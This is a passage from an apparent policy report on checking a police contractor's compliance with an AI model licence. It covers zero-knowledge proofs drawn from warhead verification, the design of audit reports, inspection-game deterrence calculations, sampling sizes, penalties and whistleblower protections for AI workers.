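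*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests photographing the detectors on film and leaving the film undeveloped while the host examines the detectors alone. If they reveal nothing secret, the host hands them over, and the inspector uses the photographs to check that nobody has tampered with them. But Marleau and colleagues warned that letting the host withhold results makes the inspector's random choices less valuable. A host whose cheating would be exposed by those choices could blame a misplaced object and ask to start again.

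Marleau and colleagues also saw no way to do without a trusted reference warhead. Without one, the test shows only that the objects are the same, and they could all be empty containers. Inspectors might take the reference from a deployed missile, but they would have to guard it from then on.

Researchers have continued to improve the equipment. Sandia developed a version called CONFIDANTE, which needs no secret preload and lets the inspector watch the measurement as it happens, according to R&D World. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) demonstrated a complete measuring system with no software or programmable parts that either side could secretly alter. But the United States and Russia have no treaty under which to use it. New START, their last nuclear arms agreement, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, the physicist Malte Göttsche told the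 German newspaper taz (*Experte über Kontrolle von Atomarsenalen*).

The idea could in principle help with the police log. Marleau and colleagues note that zero-knowledge methods can confirm the result of any computation, although doing so may take a lot of computing. The contractor might prove that every recorded subject appeared in an open case file, without showing anyone the records or the files. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes similar proofs for tracking warheads, based on a chain of coded records that a state would keep for each one. But the police proof would depend on the case files being genuine, just as the warhead test depends on its reference. It would also be hard to apply to a request about "the woman next door", which someone has to read and interpret.

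### What a bare yes or no leaves out

If the reviewer tells the provider only that the contractor complied, the provider can't tell what the review covered. The reviewer may have checked all 2 million requests or only fifty, and the contractor may have withheld the files of an entire police unit. The reviewer may also have answered an easier question than the provider had in mind, as happened with Facebook's privacy assessments.

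The provider cannot tell how much a "yes" should reassure it unless someone has also measured how often the reviewer misses a breach. Suppose the provider starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the contractor has broken the promise, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer misses half of all breaches, a "yes" lowers that chance only to about 2.6 percent. If the reviewer misses one breach in ten, a "yes" lowers it to about 0.5 percent.

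A bare "no" from the reviewer could mean one search with a mistyped name or a thousand searches about journalists. The provider would not know which, and would have to choose between suspending a service that the police may need and ignoring what may be a serious breach.

### What the assurance report can add

Some contracts already require accountants to report more than a yes or no. Under one clause in Law Insider's *Audit of Target Sample Clauses*, accountants report whether a company managing loans has followed its agreement, describe the examination behind that opinion and list the exceptions. But they may leave out any exception they consider immaterial. That would be a poor rule for the police case, since a single search can harm the person it concerns.

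The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received, and how far this allowed them to do their job. An inspected state can still refuse access, but it cannot keep the refusal out of the report. The same requirement would be useful in almost any assurance report.

For the police contractor, a monthly report might contain the following invented details.

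- **Question:** whether any request in March broke term 1 of the licence, with the term printed in full. The reviewer reports on the vaguer term 6 separately.
- **Records:** the log held 2 million entries and matched the tree heads that the contractor had sent during the month.
- **Tests:** software compared every entry with the case files open at the time, and the reviewer's staff read 3,000 entries chosen at random after the month ended.
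- **Access refused:** the contractor withheld the text of 40 entries from a sealed case. It showed the reviewer the judge's order, but the reviewer could not reach a conclusion about those entries.
- **Findings:** 11 requests concerned people whom no open case file named.
- **Errors:** an independent body added 50 forbidden requests to a test copy of the log, and the reviewer found 46.
- **Not covered:** what officers did with the answers, and any use of other companies' models.

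The report doesn't name a suspect or quote any requests, but it lets the provider ask sensible questions about the 11 searches and the 40 missing texts. It would also show a resident which promise the reviewer had tested.

Some of these figures could still reveal a secret. If the sealed case concerned the only criminal gang in a small town, its members might guess from the 40 entries that the police were watching them. The reviewer could publish a range instead of an exact number, or withhold the figure until the case was over. Describing the tests in too much detail could help the contractor evade them next time, so the report can say that software searched for addresses without listing the search terms.

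The contractor will want to see a draft, and it may have good reasons to ask for changes. Under the Convention, the inspected state receives a draft within 20 days of the inspection and can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty organisation's staff then decide what to remove. The police licence could let the contractor object to a name or a date in the same way, with the reviewer making the decision. The contractor should not be able to remove a finding or a statement that it refused access.

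The Convention also puts the detailed evidence in a separate appendix, which the organisation's staff keep under guard. In the police case, the appendix would list the number of every entry the reviewer read, the 11 forbidden requests, and the reasons for each finding. The independent body that appointed the reviewer could hold it for a back-checker or a court. If some of the files were classified, both the reviewer and the back-checker would need government clearance to read them.

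## Decide how much to inspect and what follows a breach

Reviewing a record costs money and shows another outsider something about a suspect or a witness, so the licence has to specify how much the reviewer should read. The right amount depends on what the contractor would gain from a breach and what it would lose if someone found out.

### The deterrence condition

Call the gain from an undetected breach *g* and the probability of detection *p*. If the breach comes to light, the contractor forfeits *g* and also loses an amount *L*. Compared with keeping the promise, a breach is worth on average

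(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which means

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

The police contractor would gain $1 million or lose $4 million, so the threshold for the chance of detection is 20 percent. It would fall to 10 percent if *L* were $9 million and rise to 50 percent if *L* were $1 million. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state tempted to break an arms control treaty.

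A breach counts as detected here only if the reviewer examines the right records, recognises the breach and reports it (which a bribed reviewer would not do), and the provider acts on the report. If each of these four steps has a 70 percent chance of success, *p* is only 24 percent.

False alarms raise the threshold because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest contractor has a 10 percent chance of a false accusation that would cost it $1 million, keeping the promise costs it $100,000 on average. In Avenhaus's version of the condition, this raises the threshold from 20 to 22 percent.

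### Why a larger penalty may not reduce breaches

The condition treats *p* as fixed, but somebody has to decide whether to pay for each review. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, compares deciding whether to speed with deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, but police patrol more when drivers speed more. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for analyzing an opponent's behavior as if, like the weather, it didn't respond to one's choices.

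Suppose the provider decides each month whether to buy a review for $50,000. A review always finds a breach if there is one, and finding it is worth $500,000 to the provider. If the contractor always complied, the provider would save its money. If the provider never bought a review, the contractor would break the promise. Neither can stick to one choice, so in the equilibrium of this inspection game both choose at random:

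- The contractor commits a breach in 10 percent of months. At that rate a review is worth exactly what it costs, since 10 percent of $500,000 is $50,000.
- The provider buys a review in 20 percent of months. At that rate the contractor gains nothing on average from a breach.

If *L* rises from $4 million to $9 million, the contractor at first breaches less often, so the provider buys fewer reviews, and the contractor then starts breaching more again. The provider ends up reviewing 10 percent of months, and the breach rate returns to 10 percent because it depends only on what a review costs the provider and what a discovery is worth to it. This is Tsebelis's result that a larger penalty reduces enforcement and leaves violations unchanged. In this model, halving the price of a review would work better because it would halve the breach rate.

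People in experiments do not behave quite like this. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty was either 6 or 25. The theory predicted that people would steal half the time under both penalties, and that the higher penalty would cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent. The higher penalty actually reduced both, thefts more than inspections. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines deterred violations in an inspection game. Penalties seem to deter violations more than Tsebelis's model implies, but his warning still applies to a provider that writes a large penalty into the licence and then cuts the budget for reviews.

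### Committing to a rate in advance

The provider can escape the cycle by committing to a rate of review before the contractor acts. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that the inspector should commit to the same rate as before, using a "roulette wheel" or another device whose odds the inspected party can check. The inspected party then complies instead of sometimes cheating.

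At a review rate of exactly 20 percent, the police contractor neither gains nor loses on average from a breach, so the provider might commit to 21 percent. A breach would then cost the contractor $50,000 on average. The provider would spend $10,500 a month on reviews, about the same as without the commitment, but the contractor would have no reason to breach the contract in any month.

Keeping the commitment is difficult, and the same problem appears in the economics of lending. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a borrower who knows how a project turned out and a lender who can find out only through a costly audit. If audits must follow a fixed rule, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the lender audits only when the borrower reports a result too poor to pay it. Townsend then showed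 that auditing a random selection of those reports can leave both sides better off.

For example, a project earns either $100 or $200, and the borrower owes $100 after a bad result and $150 after a good one. After a good result, an honest borrower keeps $50, while one who falsely reports a bad result keeps $100 if there is no audit and nothing if there is. Auditing half of all reports of a bad result is enough to make lying no better than honesty on average, so the lender can skip the other half.

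But if the contract works, every report of a bad result is true, so the lender is paying for audits that never find a false one. Crescenzi (2013), in *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Costly State Verification*, points out that the lender will want to stop auditing, and that a borrower who foresees this may start to lie. A provider that has received two years of clean reports on the police contractor would also be tempted to stop the reviews. The licence can remove that temptation by requiring the parties to pay for a year's reviews in advance and having the independent body that appoints the reviewer also run the random draw.

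The licence should also avoid promising a fixed number of reviews. In von Stengel's model, the inspected party complies while inspections remain, then breaks the rules in every period after the last one. If the licence allowed two reviews a year and the second came in August, the contractor would know that it faced no further review until January. A separate random draw each month to decide whether to hold a review avoids this problem, because another review is always possible.

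*Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that committing to a binding inspection rate is not always in the enforcer's interest, because the enforcer can no longer adjust enforcement to actual conduct. A sensible compromise is for the licence to set a minimum rate and let the reviewer inspect more often. If checks are rare and backed by severe penalties, they also need to be accurate. Duncan and Nolan find that when audits can lead to wrongful penalties, ordinary debt contracts are often best.

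### Announce the rate and hide the timing

The contractor has to know that reviews are likely, and it may not infer this from the size of the penalty. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, ran an experiment with 675 people, some of whom could take money intended for charity. Those people knew the penalty but not the chance of detection. Higher penalties discouraged taking, but average guesses about detection barely changed with the penalty, even though enforcers chose a higher chance of detection when someone had deliberately set a higher penalty. The licence should therefore state the minimum rate of review.

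The timing of inspections matters as well as their frequency. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes a field experiment on illegal sales of hake. Where inspectors came often and on a predictable schedule, vendors hid the fish about 3.5 times as often as under any other combination of frequency and timing, because the visits gave them more practice at evading inspection. Munich's transport system had a similar problem. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. According to Avenhaus, the rate of checks was roughly what his model recommended, but regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

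*Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections, explains that uniformed inspectors deter more people than plain-clothes inspectors do, but are easier to avoid and catch fewer offenders.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers assessing AI developers ad hoc, periodically, after particular events, or unannounced at random times. It suggests that periodic reviews could provide a baseline and that events could trigger extra ones. A police licence might require a monthly review and another whenever the contractor changes its logging software. Surprise matters most for visits to the contractor's premises. It matters less for the log because the contractor can no longer alter it undetected, so it is enough to keep the choice of records secret until the month is over.

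A reviewer watching several contractors may not be able to maintain a 20 percent chance of detection for all of them. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) argue that irregular bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and they support the theory with Belgian traffic data. The deterrence condition suggests one reason. If two contractors each face a 10 percent chance of detection, neither has enough reason to comply. Choosing one at random and announcing a 20 percent chance for it would deter that contractor with the same total inspection effort.

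### How many records to read

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the requests break the promise. A record picked at random is innocent with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such records are all innocent with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the sample to have a probability *p* of containing at least one breach, the reviewer needs

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If one request in 1,000 is a breach, a 20 percent chance takes 224 records and a 95 percent chance takes 2,995. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the log, so they would be almost the same for 200 million requests as for 2 million.

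The number of records a reviewer must check depends heavily on how rare breaches are. At one breach per 100,000 requests, the reviewer must check about 22,300 records for a 20 percent chance of finding at least one breach, and about 299,600 for a 95 percent chance. These figures assume the reviewer may pick the same record twice. Without repeats, checking about 278,000 of the 2 million records would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 breaches. If there were only one forbidden search, about a suspect's neighbour, the reviewer would have to check 400,000 records for a 20 percent chance of finding it and 1.9 million for a 95 percent chance.

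In the invented March report, the reviewer's staff read 3,000 entries at random. With 20 breaches in the month, that sample alone would have had a 3 percent chance of including one, far below the 20 percent needed. If the contractor made 20 forbidden searches every month for a year, the chance would rise to about 30 percent. So whether the random sample is large enough depends partly on whether the contractor needs a month or a year to make its $1 million.

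If the reviewer found no breaches in a sample of 3,000, they could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one request in 1,000 broke the promise, which would still allow nearly 2,000 breaches in the month. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a breach when they read it. One who recognises 92 percent of breaches needs about 24,300 records instead of 22,300 for a 20 percent chance of finding a breach in the rarer case.

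The licence should set a minimum sample. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026), which simulates how audited parties exploit different kinds of audit, tests a rule that flags any audited report with fewer than 500 samples. Reading 500 police records would give a 39 percent chance of finding a breach if one record in 1,000 contained one, but only a 0.5 percent chance if one in 100,000 did.

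### What automated flags are worth

Software can check every record and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose it flags 90 percent of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted ones. In a month with 20 breaches among 2 million requests, it would flag about 18 of the breaches and about 20,000 permitted requests.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 20 | 18 |
| Permitted | 1,999,980 | about 20,000 |
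| Total | 2,000,000 | about 20,018 |

Fewer than one flag in 1,000 points to a real breach. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 670 hours a month, or the full-time work of four people. The number of flags is almost no evidence of guilt, since a contractor with no breaches would also get about 20,000. A licence that suspended the service after any flag would suspend it every month.

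Still, the flags are a much better place to look than the log as a whole. If the reviewer's staff read 3,000 randomly chosen flags, they would have about a 95 percent chance of reading at least one real breach, compared with 3 percent for 3,000 records from the whole log.

Human readers make mistakes too. If they read all the flags and wrongly confirm one false flag in 1,000, they will report about 20 breaches that never happened, along with 18 real ones. The contractor should therefore have a chance to answer each finding before it has any consequences. Setting a stricter threshold for the software to flag something would reduce the false flags, but the software would probably also miss more breaches.

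### Looking where breaches are likely

Flagging is one kind of risk-based sampling, in which the reviewer reads more of the records most likely to contain a breach. Avenhaus reports that, in models of arms control, inspectors should put the most effort where violations are most profitable, and that violations will also be concentrated there. For the police contractor, the reviewer might read more of the searches made late at night, under case files opened that day, and by officers with earlier breaches.

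Suppose these groups make up 100,000 of the 2 million requests and contain 16 of the 20 breaches. Reading 3,000 of those requests gives about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one breach, well above the 20 percent threshold. This assumes that the reviewer is right about where breaches occur and that the contractor hasn't worked out how the reviewer chooses requests. If staff learned that the reviewer concentrated on the night shift, they could make the forbidden searches at noon, and the chance would fall to zero.

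The reviewer should therefore keep the criteria secret, change them from time to time, and also check a small random sample from the rest of the log. The sample alone would not deter much. If someone moved 20 breaches into the other 1.9 million records, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1 percent chance of catching any of them. Over many months, though, sampling could show that the criteria were missing breaches.

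Reviewing past offenders more often gives officers another reason to comply, because a breach now means more reviews later. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested such a system by moving participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, according to their record. Compliance responded less sharply than the theory predicted. An officer's record may help show where to look, but it would be unwise to cut the number of reviews in the expectation that this targeting will deter breaches.

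### What a breach should cost

The contractor's $4 million loss has to come from somewhere. A licence can attach several consequences to a breach.

| Consequence | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cure period: a deadline for putting things right | Missing records or an expired case file | Costs a deliberate offender very little |
| Escrow: a neutral party holds the contractor's money and pays it out after a confirmed breach | Breaches that the parties can price in advance | The deposit may be too small |
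| Suspension of the service | A continuing breach, or refusal to let the reviewer in | Also stops lawful police work |
| Termination of the licence | Deliberate or repeated breaches | The provider loses a customer and its hold over the contractor |
| Disclosure to a regulator, the public or the people affected | Breaches that harm outsiders | May reveal a police secret |

A cure period that applies to every breach can undo deterrence. Suppose a contractor caught profiling the neighbour has 30 days to delete the profile and pays nothing if it does. It forfeits its gain, but *L* is zero, so the threshold *g* / (*g* + *L*) becomes 100 percent. The contractor can then expect to gain from trying unless detection is certain. The licence should therefore limit cure periods to faults that the contractor can fully repair and did not commit on purpose.

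The provider does not have to sue for money held in escrow, because the escrow agent can pay it as soon as the reviewer confirms the breach and the time for objections has passed. If a deposit of $1 million were all the contractor could lose, deterring a breach would require a 50 percent chance of detection, so a small deposit needs to be combined with other consequences. The parties should base the amount on a reasonable estimate of the harm, since many courts will not enforce a penalty in a contract.

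Suspension and termination can hurt the contractor far more than losing a deposit, but they also harm the police and the public. The licence can limit that harm by providing for the suspension of one officer's account or one unit before the whole service. Of the five, only disclosure tells the neighbour anything. The reviewer could publish the number and type of breaches without names, and the licence could require a private notice to the person concerned once notice would no longer endanger an investigation.

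### Penalties that nobody will impose

A severe penalty is tempting because it lowers the threshold. With *L* at $19 million, the contractor would need to face only a 5 percent chance of losing it. But the provider has to be willing to act. If *c* is the probability that the penalty follows once the reviewer has found a breach, and the contractor otherwise keeps its gain, the condition becomes

*p* × *c* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

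where *p* now covers only the finding of the breach. If the provider would impose the $19 million penalty one time in ten, the reviewer would have to find half of all breaches. A $4 million penalty imposed nine times in ten would require the reviewer to find only about 22 percent. And if the provider would impose the larger penalty in fewer than 5 percent of cases, even certain discovery would not deter the contractor.

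There is some evidence that severe penalties make people reluctant to punish. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants acting as judges were less likely to punish a suspected thief when the fine was high and the evidence uncertain. The 2015 version, under the same title, explains that this reluctance weakens the deterrent effect of high fines.

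A provider may also hesitate to terminate because it would lose the contractor's fees and could disrupt police investigations. A powerful customer can also retaliate, as the Pentagon did over Anthropic's usage restrictions. If termination is the only remedy in the licence, the contractor can reasonably expect the provider to overlook a small breach, such as a few searches about a neighbour.

Smaller consequences that follow automatically are more believable. After a confirmed forbidden search, the licence could require that the officer's account be suspended the same day and a fixed sum released from escrow, with no decision by the provider. A third deliberate breach within a year could lead to suspension of the whole unit unless the independent body agreed to a delay. The provider would then have to decide only whether to terminate, and the contractor would already have paid for each breach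 by that point.

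## Give insiders a protected channel for reporting breaches

A reviewer who reads a random sample of the police contractor's log will probably miss a single forbidden search. An engineer who saw the search could send the reviewer its entry number. Insiders also know things that no log contains. One may have heard an officer explain why they wanted the address of a suspect's sister, or seen colleagues copy permitted answers into a spreadsheet. Another may know of a machine that isn't connected to the log.

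Even a few people with a small chance of reporting can affect deterrence. Suppose random reviews give a 10 percent chance of detecting a breach, half of what it takes to deter the contractor. If three employees know of the breach and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of detection rises to

1 − 0.9 × 0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.23

That is enough. But the three may share a manager and the same fears, and if they would all report or all stay silent, the figure is only about 15 percent.

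Employees can report a breach only if they recognise it as one, so the licence should require the contractor to show them the restriction and tell them where to report. SB 53, a California law on AI developers, similarly requires employers to give employees written notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

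### Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19 percent of them, industry regulators 16 percent, auditors and the media 14 percent each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 6 percent. People whose job was to look for fraud found 35 percent of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules, and slightly more than half afterwards.

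These figures cover only frauds that came to light, so we can't tell from them what share of all fraud employees reveal. Corporate fraud also tends to leave traces in published accounts that journalists or analysts can follow. A forbidden police search leaves no traces that outsiders can see, so insiders are probably more important for exposing one.

Money seems to encourage reporting. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues (2010) found that employees revealed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent in other industries, though health care may differ in other ways too. The 2007 version of their study found no sign that these rewards increased frivolous suits.

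Employees who report can also lose their jobs. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. A reward has to make up for this risk. Suppose an engineer at the police contractor would lose $600,000 if fired and thinks the chance of that is 50 percent. The expected loss is $300,000, so a $100,000 reward would not be enough. If confidentiality cut the chance to 10 percent, the expected loss would be $60,000, and the same reward would cover it.

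### From a report to an outcome

The EU's AI Office, which enforces much of the AI Act, opened a channel for insiders in November 2025. They can send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that only three staff receive the reports, and that they need the informant's consent to pass on identifying details. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report the result within three months, or six at most. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies and advised on the channel, had not been able to verify these protections in practice.

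A channel for the police licence could work in a similar way.

1. The engineer writes to a secure inbox from a personal device. The independent body that appoints the reviewer runs the inbox, so the message never crosses the contractor's network.
2. Two or three named staff read the report and confirm receipt within a week. They tell the reviewer what the engineer claims, but not who made the claim.
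3. The reviewer demands the log entry in question, mixed in with others chosen at random, and checks it against the case files. If the claim concerns something outside the log, such as what an officer did with an address, the reviewer asks for surveillance orders and interviews several people.
4. The contractor answers the finding before any penalty follows.
5. The staff tell the engineer through the inbox whether the reviewer confirmed the breach and what happened next, leaving out anything about suspects.

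A tamper-evident log makes reporting safer because the engineer can cite an entry number instead of copying a police file. Copying the file might be a crime, and whistleblower laws don't excuse every way of getting evidence. EU law, for example, does not protect someone who hacks into a system to get proof, according to the German article *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*.

Step 5 matters because an engineer who hears nothing may assume that nobody read the report, and then give up or go to a journalist. Under SB 53, large developers must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

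### Where to send a report

A company hotline is often the quickest option because its staff know the systems and may be able to stop a breach the same day. But they also work for the company that profits from the breach. Secrecy rules can stop a report if hotline staff are not allowed to see the case file or to tell the provider what they found. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to tell their boards every quarter about reports and the company's response.

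A regulator can demand documents and impose fines, but a secrecy agreement may scare employees out of talking to the regulator. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million in shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company backed down after press coverage.

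The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first used the rule against a company's agreement in 2015. KBR, an engineering company, had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a form that threatened discipline if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. KBR paid $130,000, even though the SEC knew of nobody the form had silenced. The rule would help the police engineer only if the contractor had also broken securities law, for example by misleading its investors about the profiling.

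An inspector general investigates a government body from within, with some independence from its head, and can have clearance to see classified evidence. US intelligence employees and contractors can report an "urgent concern" to one, which means a serious abuse or violation of law involving classified information, but not a disagreement about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the agency, who has 7 days to forward it to Congress's intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can approach the committees, but must first give notice and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

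In 2019, the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent, but the acting director did not forward it by the seven-day deadline. The Justice Department had advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern under the law. The committees knew that a complaint existed only because the inspector general told them. A licence that sets similar deadlines should therefore have the inbox notify a second body whenever a report arrives.

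A legislative committee can question officials and change the law, and the agency it oversees cannot dismiss it. But it usually can't order a contractor to stop, and its members may use a report for political purposes. Classification can also block reports to a committee, because an employee who gives secrets to a member of Congress without following the procedure may lose their security clearance and job.

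### Why an investigator should not respond too predictably

Suppose only one engineer could have seen a breach, and the reviewer visits the contractor only after receiving a report. Any visit then reveals that the engineer reported the breach, so the contractor can warn the engineer in advance that they will lose their job if a reviewer visits. If the engineer stays silent, no visit takes place, and the contractor never has to carry out the threat.

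*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, models this problem. A principal uses a monitor's messages to decide when to intervene against an agent who may be misbehaving, and the agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. In the police case, the reviewer is the principal, the engineer is the monitor and the contractor is the agent. The paper shows that a principal who responds too closely to the messages stops receiving them, because each intervention reveals to the agent what the monitor said. The principal has to make interventions less revealing by sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes not intervening after one.

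For example, the reviewer might visit in 80 percent of months with a report and 20 percent of months without one. If a report arrives in one month out of ten, the reviewer visits with a report in 8 percent of all months and without one in 18 percent. Only about 31 percent of visits follow a report, so a visit no longer shows that the engineer made one.

Random visits also make it expensive for the contractor to threaten an engineer into silence. The engineer will believe the threat only if the contractor is ready to fire them after any visit, even if they said nothing. If replacing an engineer costs $300,000 and random visits happen in 20 percent of months, the threat would cost the contractor an average of $60,000 a month. With visits in only 2 percent of months, it would cost $6,000.

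The drawback is that the reviewer ignores one report in five, at least for that month. This is hard to defend if someone is in danger, so the licence could make an exception for emergencies. In other cases the reviewer can check the log straight away, hiding the reported entry among random ones, and visit later. The licence already requires random reviews, so using them to hide the checks that reports prompt adds little cost.

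Random timing does not protect the engineer if the reviewer's questions reveal who made the report. A reviewer who goes straight to the one computer holding the secret spreadsheet effectively identifies the person who reported it. It would be safer to inspect several computers and ask staff in several units the same questions.

The model also suggests caution about an empty inbox. Staff may have seen no breaches, or they may be too frightened to report them.

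### False and malicious reports

An employee passed over for promotion might accuse a rival of spying on a neighbour. The reviewer can quickly check a claim about a logged search, but investigating the rival's motives may take weeks of interviews and damage an innocent person's reputation. A reward could also tempt an engineer to make a forbidden search from a colleague's account, report it and collect the money. The licence should therefore require the reviewer to establish who made the search before any reward is paid, and bar payment to anyone who took part.

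Whistleblower laws generally protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. This seems a sensible compromise, since protecting every report would also protect liars, while protecting only accurate ones would leave an engineer who had seen part of a breach at risk if they were wrong about the rest. Under SB 53, certain employees can use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under that provision if the company discovered their name and punished them.

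Employers also worry that a worker who expects to be fired will file a report to gain protection. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes presuming retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, which could make this more tempting. The employer could still rebut the presumption with evidence, such as poor reviews from before the report.

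Without such a presumption, the employee has to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her raising concerns about a product launch and child safety. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. An outsider cannot tell from these facts which side is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a case.

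*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows that heavy penalties can make reports less believable, using a model of a boss who may abuse several people. If the punishment is large enough, a boss who has abused one person has good reason to leave the others alone. A real victim then expects little support from the others and hesitates to report. In the model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and abuse can become common. One remedy is to reduce the punishment, which is another reason not to make termination the only penalty in the police licence. This matters most when the decision depends on people supporting each other's accounts, and less when a log can confirm a single report.

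### What protects AI workers in late 2026

SB 53 and the EU channel, two of the three main protections for AI workers, already exist. The third, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is still a bill in the US Congress. None of the three protects someone merely for reporting that a customer broke a contract.

| Protection | Who can report | What they can report | Does it cover a customer's breach? |
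|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees of the largest AI developers | Violations of law, and for some safety staff, catastrophic risks | Not if the customer only broke its licence |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and independent contractors, at AI developers or other companies | Violations of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, and failures to respond to a serious danger | Only if the breach also falls into one of those categories |
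| EU AI Office channel | People who work with AI providers, and apparently deployers | Violations of the AI Act, and some other dangers | Perhaps, if the breach also violates the Act |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Any employee of a covered developer can report a violation of the law to the authorities. Only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents have protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. That danger must come from the developer's own activities and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Crimes that a human directs a model to commit do not count.

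These new protections would therefore not cover the police contractor's engineer, because the contractor is not a frontier developer. California's general whistleblower law might protect the engineer if the profiling was illegal, but not if it only broke the licence. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this exclusion, noting that atomic bomb tests in Nevada were lawful but killed some people and damaged the health of others.

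Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, although employees can also sue for damages.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, is much broader. It would cover the use of AI as well as its development, and employees could report violations by others as well as by their employer. An engineer at the police contractor could report illegal profiling to a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. An employee of the provider who learned of the profiling could do the same. If the contractor retaliated, the engineer could get their job back with twice the lost pay. No employment contract could waive these rights.

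The bill doesn't cover violations of state law, which would matter if only a state law banned the profiling. Gitau and colleagues also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee warning of a danger would have to show that the company had handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however weak. Gitau and colleagues would also fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for retaliation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

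The bill also may not protect researchers at outside organisations that test AI models from retaliation by the developer, because they work for the testing organisation. The staff of an independent reviewer could have the same problem. Narrow definitions caused similar trouble under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Two senators who had written its whistleblower section complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of the dismissed cases came from employees of a private subsidiary rather than the listed company.

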